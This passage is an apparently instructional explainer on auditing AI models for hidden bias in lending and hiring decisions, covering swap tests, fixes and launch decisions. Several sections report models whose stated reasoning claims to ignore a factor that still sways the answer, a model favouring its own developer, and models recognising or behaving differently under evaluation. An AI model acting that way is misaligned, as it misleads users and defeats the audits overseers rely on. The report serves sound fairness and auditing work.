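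The table leaves out the other six models because they cited religion too often for the search to count it as hidden, so religion may have affected their decisions too.

The search also found the race and gender effects in hiring that Karvonen and Marks had found by hand on the same résumés. Across all three tasks, every gender effect it reported favoured women and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. The English and tone effects are more useful to a lender, because a test limited to race, sex and religion would have missed them.

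### How much a clean result is worth

To test the search, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B. For each of 20 concepts, they instructed the model to favour one side or the other, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases (85%) and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the model that reads the stated reasons misclassified them as citing the concept.

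The result is good, but the test was fairly easy. The model was instructed to "always" approve one version and reject the other, whereas the real effects in the loan task were at most six points. The planted concepts also came from the list the search had already proposed, so the test doesn't measure how often o3 fails to think of a relevant concept. Because o3 saw only 30 applications per task, a lender should add any other influences it suspects to the list.

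Repeating the search gives a better idea of how reliably it detects small effects. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B with the loan data, it found a gender effect every time and the effects of English and tone four times, but an ethnicity effect only twice. The direction of an effect never changed between runs. A lender can therefore take a positive result fairly seriously, but a single run that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is no effect.

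### When English matters to a loan

Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether an influence is legitimate. English proficiency shows how much work that leaves.

One legitimate reason for a lender to care about an applicant's English is that errors might make it unclear whether, for example, $4,000 is the monthly income or the amount owed. The lender can resolve this by asking. Such ambiguity also doesn't explain the results above, because both versions were meant to contain the same financial details.

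Another possible reason is that the applicant may misunderstand the contract. That supports explaining or translating the terms, and grammatical mistakes are poor evidence that someone can't read a repayment schedule. A lender might also argue that weak English makes it harder to find a new job, but the applicant's work history is more direct evidence of how easily they could find one.

English could matter more if the loan were for a business that depended on it, such as a copywriting agency. For an ordinary personal loan, it belongs with writing style under "should not matter".

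The greater concern is national origin, which US lending law protects. People who grew up speaking another language make more mistakes in English, and different ones, so a model that penalises those mistakes will tend to penalise immigrants. Native speakers make mistakes too, however, and a model might simply dislike carelessness. A lender can separate these explanations by varying the kind of error and the name. With invented approval rates, the results might be:

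| Name on the application | Correct English | Typing slips | Errors typical of a second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Clark | 70% | 69% | 66% |
| Li Wei | 70% | 69% | 62% |

Typing slips lowered both applicants' scores by one point, which looks like a mild penalty for carelessness. Second-language errors lowered Emily Clark's score by four points and Li Wei's by eight. The model is reacting to the kind of mistake, and more strongly when the name also suggests a foreign origin. This would be hard to defend as a concern about clarity. If typing slips had lowered scores as much as second-language errors under both names, national origin would be a less likely explanation, but the model would still put people who learned English later in life at a disadvantage.

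Arcuschin and colleagues found that QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it. To test whether models favoured language skills in general, they added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and tested four other models. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5 percentage points, French and German had little effect, and Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. This suggests that the models were partly responding to ethnicity or culture, but no result was statistically significant after correction, so the explanation needs further testing.

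### Reasons that cite a factor or dismiss it

The search for hidden influences excludes those that the model mentions, some of which have much larger effects. In hiring tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, English proficiency changed the interview rate by 21.5 points, and 79% of responses cited it. Moving a candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised the rate by 20 points, and every response cited location.

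An influence is easier to find when the model mentions it, but mentioning it doesn't make it proper. A loan officer who writes "denied because the applicant is Catholic" is honest about the reason, but the decision is still unlawful. An employer might have a good reason to prefer local candidates for an office job but not for a remote one, and the model's explanation isn't enough to tell which case applies. Anyone who copies the search should keep the results it sets aside and compare those with the written standard too.

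A model's claim that a factor is irrelevant, like its silence, doesn't show that the factor had no effect. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models did. In university admissions, it sometimes counted them in an applicant's favour, saying for instance that a student "adds diversity value", though nobody had asked it to. In loan decisions, it noted them but called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". They may have had no effect on a given loan decision, but only a swap can show that.

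Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, give a clear example of a model failing to ignore something it said it was ignoring. They asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user had a bet in which an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause and one on the other side would send it to a bad cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 needed to stay at or below 40 million to help the good cause. Its summarised reasoning began at 54 million and moved down through 48 million and 41 million to a final answer of 36 million. As it revised the figure, the model repeatedly said that it was ignoring the bet and giving an honest estimate.

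Making an estimate about giraffes is very different from deciding on a loan, and Qwen models in the same test often openly mentioned aiming for the good cause. But Betley and colleagues also found undisclosed influence in more ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user named OpenAI.

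The search by Arcuschin and colleagues can miss an influence that the model denies, because their definition counts a dismissal such as "not a factor" as citing the concept. If a model's responses often state that religion is being ignored, but religion still affects its decisions, that influence would drop out of the results. Betley and colleagues sort responses by whether they contain an admission of bias, a mention of possible bias, no mention or a denial. A lender would do better with these four categories than with a yes or no, and should treat a denial followed by a consistent effect as the most misleading case.

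### Does more reasoning help?

*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (Pan, Daly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether thinking for longer helps a model disregard irrelevant details such as an applicant's sex. It used three open-weight models, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each model predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would default on a credit card, both with its reasoning switched on and with it off. The researchers swapped the person's sex in the income and credit tasks and their race in the reoffending task.

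Across 41,404 pairs, reasoning removed 620 flips but created 3,508, raising the flip rate from 1.7% to 8.6%. New flips outnumbered removed ones for every model on every task. The models were also confident in the new flips, where the average gap between the two versions' probabilities of "yes" rose from 2 percentage points to 84.

In 1,638 of the new flips, the models answered "yes" only for the male or White version, and in 1,870 only for the female or non-White version. This nearly even split is hard to interpret because "yes" means a high income in one task and a new crime in another. The results for individual tasks are more worrying. When QwQ-32B reasoned about reoffending, it predicted a new crime only for the non-White version in 269 new flips and only for the White version in 82. In the new flips on credit cards, QwQ-32B more often predicted default only for women, while DeepSeek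 more often predicted it only for men.

Pan and colleagues always had the models choose their most likely next word, so random sampling did not cause the flips. But they did not compare the swaps with harmless rewordings. A long chain of reasoning gives any small change in wording more chances to change the model's answer, so many of the evenly split flips may be ordinary instability, though that can't explain a split of 269 to 82.

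Training a model to reason also did not make it more likely to mention its influences. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which shares its base model but did not have the same training in reasoning. On the loan task, each had three hidden influences, though not the same ones. For both models, the search set aside about 97% of significant effects because the model cited them.

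### Names compared with other details

Pan and colleagues varied how the model reaches a decision. Basu and Chakraborty instead compared swaps of different kinds of detail, using 11 models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Changing names or other demographic details flipped 2.2% of decisions on average, compared with 5.8% for prestige swaps and 5.0% for changes in framing, such as saying that 5% of patients died instead of that 95% survived. In lending, demographic swaps flipped no decisions.

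That zero doesn't rule out an effect, because each model judged only about ten lending pairs. Even with all 11 models combined, the true flip rate could be as high as 3.4%. Invented cases may also be too simple. When Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-5.2 cases based on real criminal records, swapping names and race flipped 7.5% of its decisions, compared with 3.7% across all 11 models on invented criminal cases.

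The comparison still supports looking beyond demographics, but a larger effect isn't necessarily worse. Some of the prestige swaps replaced JP Morgan's top analyst with a retail investor's blog, and an investor could reasonably trust the analyst more. Framing is easier to judge, because the two statements about patients contain the same information and should lead to the same decision.

### Results on later models

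All seven models in the search by Arcuschin and colleagues date from 2025, and effects can change direction between model generations. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on matched résumés. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. The racial gap tended to reverse in later models, which either favoured women or showed no gender gap.

Vohra and Ravikiran's null result for names covers newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They switched reasoning off where they could. In a small rerun of one task on two models with reasoning on, the effect of race on ratings moved closer to zero. This is compatible with the results on reasoning and flips, because an average effect can shrink while more individual decisions flip.

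Vohra and Ravikiran also found that when four identical applications appeared side by side under different names, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time without any prompting. The rate fell to 2% when the applications also differed in quality. To make the test harder to recognise, a tester should show the model one version at a time, or mix the swaps with realistic differences between applicants.

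Even if names now matter less, other background information still affects models' decisions. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. In October 2026, six models judged six pitches each, and founders from elite universities got significantly more money in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch.

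These studies of later models tested only details that the researchers had chosen in advance, so they don't show what an open search would find. A lender can run an open search on its own model fairly cheaply. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that for 1,000 applications and 100 concepts, preparing the pairs costs about $80 to $200 and testing each model costs about $10 to $350. The lender should test with the same reasoning mode and other settings it plans to use at launch.

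## Ways to fix unwanted reliance and what they cost

When a model relies on a detail that has no permitted route to its decisions, the obvious fix is to delete the detail and retrain. If a lender deletes the postcode, its model will pass any postcode-swap test because it no longer receives a postcode, but applicants from the two districts may still get much the same decisions as before.

### How a model rebuilds a deleted detail

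Suppose a lender serves two districts with equal populations, and 4% of borrowers in the northern district and 8% in the southern district have defaulted. A model that uses the postcode learns these rates, so its predictions for the two districts differ by four percentage points. The lender deletes the postcode, but each application still names a bank branch, and 90% of people in each district use their local one.

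The northern branch's customers are therefore 90% northerners, and the model learns a default rate for them of 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 8% = 4.4%. For the southern branch it learns 7.6%. The average prediction is now 4.7% for northerners and 7.3% for southerners, so about two-thirds of the original gap remains. Further clues restore more of it, if each one also matches the applicant's district 90% of the time:

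| Location clues in the application | Gap between districts |
|---|---|
| Postcode | 4.0 points |
| Branch only | 2.6 points |
| Branch and phone area code | 3.1 points |
| Branch, phone area code and employer's district | 3.6 points |

Deleting an input is suitable when it adds little accuracy and the other inputs don't reveal it. The lender can check the second condition by training another model to predict the deleted postcode from the remaining inputs. Deletion can also hurt the people it is meant to protect, as it did in Gillis's simulation of unfair college admissions.

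Proxy information is especially hard to remove from résumés. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 résumés without names and added languages, hobbies and activities associated with four ethnic groups and two sexes in Singapore. The language models they tested guessed ethnicity with F1 scores from 0.925 to 0.997 and sex with scores from 0.911 to 0.980. The listed languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity. The added details were deliberately stereotypical, so real résumés probably reveal less, but they may still reveal ethnicity or sex if an employer removes only the names.

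Masking replaces a detail with a neutral placeholder. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models score 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format under male and female names. Women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Masking the names removed nearly all of this effect in four of the models. This was expected, because the names were the only difference between the versions. The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused to evaluate 42% of the masked résumés, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. An employer should check how often a model refuses masked résumés before relying on masking.

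Masking can also make a model give different groups the same wrong score. Garg and colleagues replaced identity words with a single marker when training a model to detect toxic comments. The masked model no longer distinguished "Some people are gay" from "Some people are straight", but it rated both 61% likely to be toxic. It gave the same rating to the sentences about Jewish and Muslim people but only 16% to the one about Christians, because "Christian" was not on the list of words to mask.

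### Coarser details and direct measures

A lender that needs some information about location can replace postcodes with larger areas. How well this hides group membership depends on where the boundaries fall. Suppose group B makes up 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of four districts with equal populations. If the lender merges the first two and the last two, group B makes up 80% of one area and 20% of the other, so the area is still a strong clue to whether someone belongs to group B. If it merges the first with the last and the middle two with each other, group B makes up half of each area, so the area gives no information about group membership.

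Choosing boundaries for that reason carries the same legal risk as any other fix that takes group membership into account. Larger areas also lose legitimate information, since a street on a flood plain gets the same value as one on a hill in the same area. Coarsening works best when the fine detail adds little accuracy.

If the detail has a permitted route, it is usually better to replace it with a measure of what it stood for. A mortgage lender can drop the postcode and give the model each property's flood risk and the volatility of local house prices. This costs money and sometimes reduces privacy, and the new measure can itself be a proxy. Upstart, for instance, switched from colleges' test scores to their graduates' incomes, but still judged applicants by other people at their college. The lender should check whether the new measure improves predictions within each group, and whether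 applicants from equally flood-prone districts now get similar decisions.

### Training on swapped pairs

A developer can also train the model to ignore unwanted differences between inputs, rather than changing the inputs themselves. The simplest way is to add copies of the training examples with the unwanted detail swapped and the correct answer kept the same. If a manager's review of a man led to a promotion, the developer adds the same review about a woman, also labelled "promote". This is easy with any model the developer can train, but it makes the training data larger and only indirectly encourages the model to score both versions equally.

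Counterfactual logit pairing penalises unequal scores directly. Garg and colleagues train the model to minimise:

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|

J(f(x), y) is the ordinary training loss, which grows as the model's prediction f(x) for text x gets further from the correct answer y. g(x) is the model's score for x in log-odds, and g(x′) is its score for a swapped version of x. E is the average over the possible swaps, though in practice the training program picks one at random each time. The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily the penalty counts. If a model gives an employee a 60% chance of promotion when the text says "he" and 50% when it says "she", the log-odds are 0.41 and 0, so the pair adds 0.41λ to the loss.

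Garg and colleagues used 35 identity words in training and held out others for testing. The table gives their results in percentage points. The swap gap is the average change in predicted toxicity when one identity word replaces another in a short, harmless comment. The last two columns give the average difference between identity groups in how often the model classified comments correctly.

| Method | Swap gap, training words | Swap gap, unseen words | Group difference, toxic comments | Group difference, harmless comments |
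|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Masking | 0.0 | 9.0 | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Swapped copies | 12.7 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 4.1 |

With the heavy penalty, the model looks almost perfect on the words it was trained on but is only slightly better than the original on new ones. It also protects groups less equally from toxic comments. The light penalty halves the swap gap on the training words and improves both group measures. Overall accuracy is nearly identical for every method, so it doesn't reveal these differences.

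The heavy penalty probably worked by making the identity words almost interchangeable inside the model. The average similarity between their internal representations rose from 0.25 to 0.87, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Applying the penalty only to harmless comments didn't prevent this, so the model also lost distinctions it needed to recognise insults.

### When to leave a difference alone

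Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow includes a version of this method. In its example, the method reduces the flip rate from about 13% to 1.3% for comments about women and from about 14% to 1.4% for comments about men. These rates were measured on the same gender terms that the training penalised. The data contained too few comments about transgender people and other gender groups to include them, so the fix was not tested on these groups, which may have needed it most.

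TensorFlow's *Counterfactual Logit Pairing for Model Remediation* advises against the method when an identity term should change the answer, as in a model that detects which group a text mentions. It says the method is less beneficial when the unwanted link does not harm users. It also says the method is not meant for predictions about individuals, such as those made by altering a person's identity. Under that guidance, a lender should not simply pair applications with different races. A model that scores performance reviews is a borderline case, because swapping identity terms changes words in the review, but the prediction is about an employee.

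Before retraining a model to reduce unwanted reliance, a developer should consider how often changing the background or proxy information flips the model's decision, and how much harm each flip does. A 0.5% flip rate could justify retraining a model that decides mortgages, since 250 of 50,000 applicants would get a different decision. A 10% rate might be tolerable in a model that only sorts comments into folders for a person to read.

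### Searching for a better model

Sometimes no single input is to blame, and the lender has to compare whole models. Equally accurate models can treat groups very differently because they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two groups contains 50 applicants, 40 of whom would repay. Two models correctly deny everyone who would default, but each also wrongly denies 20 people who would repay:

| | Wrongly denied, group A | Wrongly denied, group B | Approval rates, A and B | Accuracy |
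|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5 | 15 | 70% and 50% | 80% |
| Model 2 | 10 | 10 | 60% and 60% | 80% |

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that if a model falls short of the best possible accuracy, another model with similar accuracy but different predictions must exist. A company can therefore almost always find a model with a smaller disparity than its current one, though it is hard to prove that no model has a smaller disparity still. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) attributes the differences between such models to choices of data, inputs and model type, noise in the data, and randomness in training, where changing only the random seed can produce a different model.

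Hays, Laufer and colleagues trained about four million small models on three public datasets, including US mortgage applications (*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, 2025). The spread between the highest and lowest disparity was often about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%, so the model with the lowest disparity was usually almost as accurate as the others. The main exception was one type of model on the mortgage data, where choosing the lowest disparity could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

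The search can stop when another retraining is unlikely to help much. After 60 random retrainings, the chance that the next model will be the best so far is 1 in 61. If the best model has a gap of six points, one more attempt would narrow it by at most about 0.1 points on average. Hays and colleagues turn this idea into a stopping rule with a statistical guarantee, which a lender could show to a court. In their tests, after about 60 models, each additional model brought a gain of only hundredths of a percent.

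The models each cost a tiny fraction of a cent to train, but they learned from samples of only 3,000 records. A lender with millions of records would pay more per model and would probably find less variation.

Searching through many models also tends to make the best one's gap look smaller than it is. If 60 models all have a true gap of six points and each measurement has a random error of about one point, the smallest measured gap will be about 3.7 points. The lender should therefore measure the chosen model again on applications that were not used in the search. It should also rerun the postcode swap, because a model with a smaller overall gap can still penalise a district. Before the search starts, the lender should set a limit on how much accuracy it will give up, which would have avoided most of Upstart's dispute with its monitor.

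Many lenders may never get as far as a fix. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study of fair-lending staff, found that one firm searched thoroughly while another often didn't test ordinary credit models, partly because its staff weren't sure what they would change. Many interviewees said the work could turn into documenting why a disparity was legal instead of trying to reduce it.

### Telling a language model to ignore a trait

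A company that uses another firm's language model usually can't retrain it, so it may add an instruction such as "do not consider race or gender". This costs almost nothing, and it worked in early tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the instruction still works when the prompt looks more like one a real employer would use.

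In one study, models decided whether to interview candidates based on real résumés from information technology workers, with the names and pronouns changed to suggest a Black or White man or woman. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open-weight models. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fairness principles. Two of the instructions warned against favouring disadvantaged groups.

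In the simple version of the task, the instructions appeared to work, with racial gaps below about 2 points in the open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's public careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no.

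Asking those three for a short explanation first removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Averaged over the four instructions, the gaps across the experiments reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the diversity language from Meta's text made little difference, so that wording was probably not the cause.

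Karvonen and Marks don't establish exactly why the instructions failed. The most plausible explanation is that an instruction leaves the information about race and gender in the model and relies on the model to disregard it in every context, so small changes in context can undo the instruction's effect. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated reasoning didn't reveal the problem either. It never mentioned race or gender in 63 cases where the model's decision flipped.

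Later work by Hoffstedde and colleagues supports this. They told their models to disregard names and gender completely, but the advantage for women fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, which was not a significant change. They tried only one wording, so a better one might exist.

Instructions can also make a model's decisions worse. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tested two small models on invented university and job applications. Telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate more than doubled its racial disparity in hiring. Several other instructions reduced the disparity to zero, but only because the model then rejected everyone, which would earn it a perfect score on a swap test.

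### Editing the model's internal representations

A developer with access to a model's internals can try to remove the information instead. As a model reads a text, it turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged these separately for texts about Black people and texts about White people, and used the difference to find a direction that represents race. They found a direction for gender the same way.

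They then changed the activations while the model read each résumé:

v′ = v − Σ(⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here v is the original activation and u is the direction for race or gender. ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the activation lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about White people average 3 on the race direction and texts about Black people average 1, the edit sets every activation's value on that direction to 2. It does this for both traits, at every word and in every layer.

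The edit reduced the gaps in the open-weight models to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black or mostly White college, which masking names would not have hidden. It did so even though Karvonen and Marks had found the direction using other texts.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic setting, it also lowered the share of candidates Mistral accepted from 39.7% to 32.9% and raised the share Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%.

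Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to correcting bias, but that can't easily explain the largest one. Raising White candidates' rate to match Black candidates' would close a 12-point gap but lift the average by only six points. The edit probably also made Gemma-3 12B more lenient overall, so an employer would need to recheck its hiring standard after applying the edit.

Nguyen and Tan's results are less encouraging. They used a different method to find where the model represents race and edited a single layer, which cut Gemma 2B's racial disparity by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. But when they presented the same kind of application as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit made the model reject almost everyone. Their models were much smaller than those of Karvonen and Marks, which may explain part of the difference, but an edit is clearly worth testing on new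 layouts.

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, applied steering, a related method, to a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Steering adds a fixed adjustment to the activations instead of moving them to a midpoint. They calculated the adjustment from pairs of records that differed in race, then tested the method on predicting urinary infections in children and reoffending by defendants.

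| How they made the pairs | Change in race's effect on predicted probability | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped only the race field | From 15.4 points lower to 16.5 points higher | 1.0 to 5.5 points lower |
| A language model also adjusted related fields | 1.8 to 8.8 points lower | 0 to 2.0 points lower |

Steering reduced the effect of race in seven of eight combinations. In the eighth, steering calculated from the reoffending data increased the effect on that same data. Anderson and colleagues suspect this happened because flipping only the race field left other fields closely linked to race unchanged. Most of the improvement was in the model's direct response to race, while race's influence through other fields stayed the same or rose slightly in several cases. Steering might therefore do little for a lender whose model mainly relies on a proxy for race.

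### When deleting words is enough

Elaborate methods need to be compared with a simple one. In one test of internal editing, a classifier was trained on short biographies of professors and nurses, chosen so that gender perfectly predicted profession. It was only 63% accurate on a balanced set. A method called SHIFT, which finds internal features related to gender and switches them off, raised accuracy to 93% after some further training.

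Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the training biographies produced a classifier with 93.7% accuracy, but that classifier used an earlier layer of the model than the SHIFT test did. At the layer used in the SHIFT test, word deletion reached only 86.5%. Even so, word deletion takes only a few lines of code and can match SHIFT, a more complicated method, on this task, because most of the information about gender is in a few obvious words.

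This is weak evidence about harder cases, such as a college that signals race or a writing style that signals national origin. Internal editing may also reveal a link that nobody thought to look for, while deletion works only on words that someone listed. An employer should try deletion first and switch to internal editing only if it does better on realistic reviews.

### Why passing the original test proves little

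A swap test is a good way to find a problem, but it becomes much less informative once a developer has trained the model to pass it. Suppose an employer trains a model with a penalty for any difference in score between "he" and "she" until swapping them no longer changes the result. The model can still score men higher by relying on "paternity leave" or "football team", which the training pairs left unchanged. Garg and colleagues' results show a simpler version of this problem, where the model learns to ignore the listed words and little else.

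Language models can also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Betley and colleagues found that telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced the influence of the charity bet on their estimates. This can happen without a model hiding anything. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) suggests that models may have learned to respond differently to common bias tests because those tests look different from the rest of their training data. Whatever the cause, good results on obvious test prompts may not carry over to real applications.

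Each fix therefore needs a test aimed at its own weakness:

| Fix | How it can fail | Test that reveals the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or mask the detail | Other inputs rebuild it | Predict the detail from what remains |
| Make it coarser | The new categories still separate groups | Predict group membership from the new categories |
| Use a direct measure | The measure is itself a proxy | Check whether it improves predictions within each group |
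| Train on swapped pairs | The model ignores only the listed words, or ignores words that matter | Swap new words, and include pairs whose right answers differ |
| Search many models | The winner's small disparity was luck | Measure it on fresh applications |
| Add an instruction | It stops working in a new context | Use the full prompt planned for launch, with several variations |
| Edit internal representations | The edit breaks in a new format or changes the overall standard | Change the layout and compare total approval rates |

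The person approving the model should require three further results after any fix. First, the model should pass swaps that nobody used to develop the fix, including new names, indirect clues and different wording. Second, outcomes for real groups should not have worsened, based on recalculated approval ratios. Third, accuracy should not fall in any group, with wrongful approvals and wrongful denials counted separately, because average accuracy can stay the same while the model becomes much worse for one group.

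Someone outside the development team should keep the new swapped pairs. If the developers see which pairs the model failed on, they can use them for training, so the next version needs to be tested on a fresh set.

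## Deciding whether to launch: two worked examples

The person approving a model has to turn the written standard, the test results and the possible fixes into one decision. Five questions help, and their order matters:

1. Is the use forbidden? If the law bars a lender from using a detail, neither a small effect nor a large profit changes that.
2. Is the effect real? The swap has to do something that chance or harmless rewording doesn't explain. If the result is inconclusive, the tester needs more pairs.
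3. Does the effect follow a permitted route? Only a reason that someone named before testing counts.
4. How much harm would it do at the expected volume? This means counting people per year, and asking how badly a wrong decision hurts them and whether they can get it reversed.
5. What would a fix cost in accuracy, money and time?

The time needed for a fix is considered last because people who already know that it will take three months are likely to look harder for a permitted route.

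| Outcome | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Launch | The use is lawful and any unexplained effect is within the written limit |
| Launch with limits | A known weakness remains, but restricting the model's volume, products or authority keeps the harm small until a set date |
| Fix and retest | The model breaks the standard, and a fix is available at a reasonable cost |
| Do not launch | The model depends on a forbidden use, or the harm is serious and no fix or limit deals with it |

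NIST's *Manage*, part of the US standards agency's playbook for AI risk, lists similar options for an organisation, which can mitigate a risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The table leaves out transferring because insurance or a vendor contract can move a lender's losses to someone else but doesn't help an applicant the model wrongly denied.

NIST also suggests considering alternatives that don't use AI, which leads to the best argument for launching an imperfect model. If loan officers already treat applicants from two districts more differently than the model would, every month of delay leaves applicants worse off. But the lender has to measure this by giving its loan officers the same swapped applications used to test the model. The argument also doesn't justify launching with a flaw that the developers could remove in a week.

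### A postcode in an unsecured loan

The numbers in this example are invented. A lender tests its model on 10,000 applications for unsecured loans. It runs each application twice, once with a postcode from an area where most people belong to the majority group and once with a postcode from a minority area. The model approves 310 applications only with the majority-area postcode and 110 only with the minority-area one. The flip rate is 4.2%, and the net effect is (310 − 110) / 10,000 = 2.0 percentage points.

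Federal law doesn't ban the use of postcodes outright. Regulation B covers them only as intentional proxies, though some states also look at their effects. So the lender can move on to the next question, but keeping the postcode after reading the results below will make intent harder to deny.

This model always gives the same output for the same fields, so the postcode caused all 420 flips. The 90% interval for the net effect is about 1.7 to 2.3 points.

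The lender's standard lists no permitted route for the postcode, because no property secures the loan. The head of lending objects that the postcode makes the model more accurate. It does so slightly, raising the AUC from 0.778 to 0.780. The AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The postcode therefore puts two more out of every 1,000 such pairs in the right order.

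When the lender retrains the model within each racial group, the postcode brings no measurable gain in AUC in either. This could mean there was too little data, so the lender should look at the intervals. Suppose the 90% interval for the gain is −0.0004 to 0.0006 in the larger group and −0.0008 to 0.0009 in the smaller one. Both rule out a gain of 0.001, which is half the overall gain of 0.002, so most of the postcode's value seems to come from telling the groups apart, which makes it a proxy. If one interval had reached 0.003, the lender still couldn't tell whether the postcode was a proxy.

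To estimate the harm, suppose 30,000 applicants a year live in minority areas and resemble the ones in the test. The model would deny about 930 of them who would get the loan with a majority-area postcode, and approve about 330 who would be denied with one. These areas as a whole would lose about 600 approvals a year, but each of the 930 would have reason to complain that their postcode changed the decision.

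Removing the postcode costs 0.002 of AUC and changes the approval rates, again with invented numbers:

| Model | Minority group | Majority group | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With postcode | 43% | 50% | 0.86 |
| Without postcode | 45% | 49.5% | 0.91 |

The lender decides to fix the model and retest it, because the postcode has no permitted route and adds almost nothing to the model's accuracy. This reason would be just as good if the approval ratio had gone down. The ratio is now also above the 0.90 threshold that Upstart's monitor used, but for the legal reasons given earlier, the lender should not remove the postcode in order to reach that number.

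Some applicants lose out under the fix. With 20,000 minority-group and 80,000 majority-group applicants a year, the new model approves 400 more people from the minority group and 400 fewer from the majority group. The committee should expect someone to ask why it approves fewer majority-group applicants. The answer is that the old model approved more of them partly because of where they lived, which barely predicted whether they would repay.

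The model no longer receives a postcode, so instead of repeating the postcode swap, the lender swaps the bank branch and phone area code together in 10,000 fresh applications. Twelve decisions change, seven against the minority area and five against the majority area. That is a flip rate of 0.12%, below the standard's limit of 0.2%. The net effect is 0.02 points, with a 90% interval from −0.04 to 0.08, and the limit is 0.1 points. On recent loans that the developers did not use for training, the AUC is still 0.778 and the predicted default rates are about right for both groups, so the lender can launch.

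If 150 decisions had changed instead, the retrained model would have been using the branch and area code to infer the postcode. The lender would then have had to start again from the second question with those two fields.

### A larger effect with a better explanation

The same lender also has a mortgage model, for which the net effect of the postcode swap is 3.1 points (also invented). A committee that compared only the net effects would worry more about this model than about the unsecured-loan model.

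But a mortgage lender has a legitimate interest in the property. This lender's standard permits the postcode to count through flood risk and property value. With both held fixed, it allows a net effect of at most one point and a flip rate of at most 2%. When the tester swaps only between postcodes matched on those two measures, the net effect falls to 0.2 points and the flip rate to 0.9%, so nearly all of the original effect comes through the permitted factors. With 10,000 pairs, the 90% interval for the net effect is about 0.0 to 0.4 points.

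The model meets the lender's standard, so the lender could launch it as it is. The lender would do better to replace the raw postcode with flood risk and property value. A postcode also correlates with other facts about a district, including how often lenders rejected its residents in the past, and the model could learn to use those the next time someone retrains it.

The new version needs a different retest because raising a property's flood risk should now make the model more cautious, and a swap that changes nothing would be a fault. The lender also has to calculate approval ratios and look at alternative models, because the Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact.

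Suppose the lender has reliable flood maps for only half of its territory. It could limit the launch to that half and keep its existing process elsewhere until it has the remaining maps. The lender should first check that the half without maps isn't where most of its minority applicants live.

### The performance-review model after masking

The employer's original model recommended promotion less often when a review said "she", so the employer masked the pronouns. It then swapped men's and women's names in 1,000 reviews. In this example too, every number is invented. The swap flips 29 recommendations, 21 against women's names and 8 against men's. McNemar's test gives:

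(21 − 8)² / (21 + 8) = 169 / 29 = 5.8, with p ≈ 0.016

When rewordings change as few words as the name swap does, 27 recommendations flip, 14 one way and 13 the other. As with the pronouns, the problem is visible in the direction of the flips, not their number.

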